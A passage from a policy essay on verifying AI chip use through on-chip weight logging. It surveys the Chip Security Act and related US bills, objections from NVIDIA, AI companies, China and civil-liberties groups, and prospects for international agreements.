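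Rapid growth makes early replacement harder to justify. When the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, about 62 percent of it is less than a year old at any time, so replacing everything at once would mostly mean scrapping new hardware. It would be much cheaper to require logging on new chips and monitor the old ones from outside until they wear out, but for several years the logs would cover only some of the chips in use.

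### Chipmakers: back doors and lost sales

NVIDIA publicly opposed outside control of its chips in 2025. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that NVIDIA chips had no back doors (hidden ways into a system), kill switches or spyware, and should never have them. He argued that built-in controls would help hackers and hostile states.

Reber's cautionary example was the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen in with legal authority. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access while the encryption kept working. The plan failed within a few years.

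The usual reply is that a log would not let anyone control the chip, that its existence would be public knowledge, and that the records leaving the chip would be hashes, from which nobody can recover the weights. This answers only part of the objection, because the logging firmware still has to interrupt the chip and read its memory, and firmware with those powers could copy weights as easily as hash them. A buyer would need to inspect the code and have some say over who signs updates before relying on these assurances.

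Reber did accept software that customers knowingly install for purposes such as diagnostics. Fleet Intelligence arguably fits that description, but customers have much less choice once NVIDIA requires it.

Chipmakers also question whether monitoring is practical. The dispute so far has been about the Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop the smuggling of exported AI chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's technical staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. Even if his account is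 right, it is weak evidence that NVIDIA could easily add a weight log, because locating a chip is much simpler than recording what it trains.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects on security grounds to the bill, including its plan to study mechanisms that would verify a chip's work or disable the chip. The risk applies to logging too, because a flaw in firmware that can read every chip's memory would be useful to thieves as well as to cheating operators.

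Some in the industry worry that foreign customers will buy from other suppliers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that industry groups fear the rules would hamper American sales abroad, and that some companies have written a letter strongly disagreeing. Supporters of the bill argue that tracking would make it easier to sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, because the seller could show that the chips had stayed there.

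That argument should be even stronger for logging. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. A location check alone cannot justify dropping such bans, since a chip in an approved building may still be doing prohibited work.

### Operators: secrets and delays

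The main risk for an AI company is that its weights, code or data could leak when an inspector tests the transcripts behind the hashes. Scher and Thiergart consider the need for access to code a major downside of re-running. The trusted cluster would have to be secure enough for a company to accept sending its most valuable files there repeatedly. Competitors could also learn from records of running time when a company's chips were unusually busy, so the inspector would have to protect those records too.

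Smaller firms may care more about delay. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a company that supplies NVIDIA hardware and has a regional hub in Malaysia. Under US rules issued in November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Rudometkin complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks faced another layer of compliance, but he was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. A log might also win over such companies if it replaced some of the paperwork.

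### States: espionage and sabotage

China has already treated chip monitoring as a security threat. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip that NVIDIA had designed for sale in China under US export rules, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and it cited claims that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors.

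The fear of remote shutdown had some basis in American proposals. The first version of the tracking bill, the US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have had the Commerce Department study ways to modify illegally acquired chips. The same list of subjects included "workload verification methods", which include weight logging. A foreign government reading that list could reasonably see logging and sabotage as parts of one programme.

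Logging can be kept separate from remote shutdown, but only if the designers take care. If chips have to wait for receipts from an outside server, whoever runs the server can stop them by not replying. Counters and anchored hashes do not create this power. Whoever controls firmware updates could still add a shutdown function later, though requiring both sides to sign each update would reduce that risk.

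Acceptance would probably depend as much on reciprocity as on the technology. An agreement could put the same log on American and Chinese chips, whereas American export rules apply to chips that other countries buy. Beijing denounced the current package of American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If China first encounters chip monitoring as a target of those bills, its officials may be less willing to accept mutual monitoring later.

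### Surveillance at home

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups fought the Clipper chip because it would have put the means of surveillance into everyone's equipment and relied on the government not to misuse it. A similar objection applies to logging, especially in a country without independent courts. Baker and colleagues themselves warn that verification could concentrate information and power if it lacks restraints.

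How much a log threatens users' privacy depends on what it records. The weights of a finished chatbot contain nothing about the people using it that day. A copy of the chip's entire memory would probably include their conversations, so the version of the design that copies everything to avoid searching for the weights is more intrusive. Workload certificates could be even more intrusive, because the software that issues them may examine users' data directly. Baker and colleagues propose limiting how many people this affects.

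The main proposed safeguard, monitoring only very large projects, would leave ordinary users and most researchers alone. But better algorithms will create pressure to lower the size threshold, and governments could then use equipment they installed for a few giant training runs to monitor many more people. A legal limit on the size of monitored facilities would help, but a later government could change it.

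### What the law requires

The Chip Security Act has moved further from activity logging as it has advanced. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Commerce would then have studied other methods, including workload verification, and could have required any it judged appropriate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

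In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a revised text for the annual defence bill. It gives Commerce a year to require a way to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The options include on-site audits, statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and ping-based location checks. Its list of subjects to study omits workload verification and methods of modifying chips. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or any mechanism on chips inside the United States.

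That last exclusion is large because most of the AI computing power sold in recent years has ended up in the United States. A log that covered only exported chips would provide no evidence about most American training.

The text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which resembles the directory Shavit proposed. But Commerce would have no logs of the chips' work to go with it.

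Commerce could still add other methods of preventing unauthorised use, but not soon. The June text gives the department up to two years to complete its first assessment of possible improvements and another two to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026 with those deadlines, a requirement based on that assessment could come as late as the end of 2030.

The inspections have a weakness too. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the committee's version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An operator that knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive, and Shavit's sampling calculations hold only if that does not happen.

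By December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it and two other bills to the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that all three were in the House's final version of the defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Faisal says the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it still deals with where chips are.

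The sales ban could make logging in China harder to arrange. If Chinese operators cannot buy American chips, they will rely more on domestic ones, and American inspectors will have to trust logging firmware from companies such as Huawei.

A separate American bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would create a whistleblower programme to encourage people to report smuggled chips, which are the ones most likely to be missing from an inspector's register. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

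Some laws require a different kind of AI log. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. Such a log might help someone investigate why a system rejected a loan application. The deployed system's own software produces this log, and it doesn't record what the chips trained.

### Diplomacy

The talks that the United States and China announced in September 2026 are about AI more broadly. Stan reported a plan for a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents, neither of which provides for inspecting chips. An incident channel also depends on each side choosing to report, which is the dependence a tamper-evident log is meant to avoid.

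On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four themes: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Independent checks could eventually include chip logs, but chip-level verification is not one of the announced themes.

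Political attitudes could change faster than the hardware. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate relatively quickly. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments might reach an agreement in months and then wait years for chips that could support it. To shorten that wait, Baker and colleagues want funding, pilot programmes and organised attempts to break the proposed systems to begin before there is an agreement. Companies could volunteer for the pilots, and NIST could run a public contest to find flaws in the systems.
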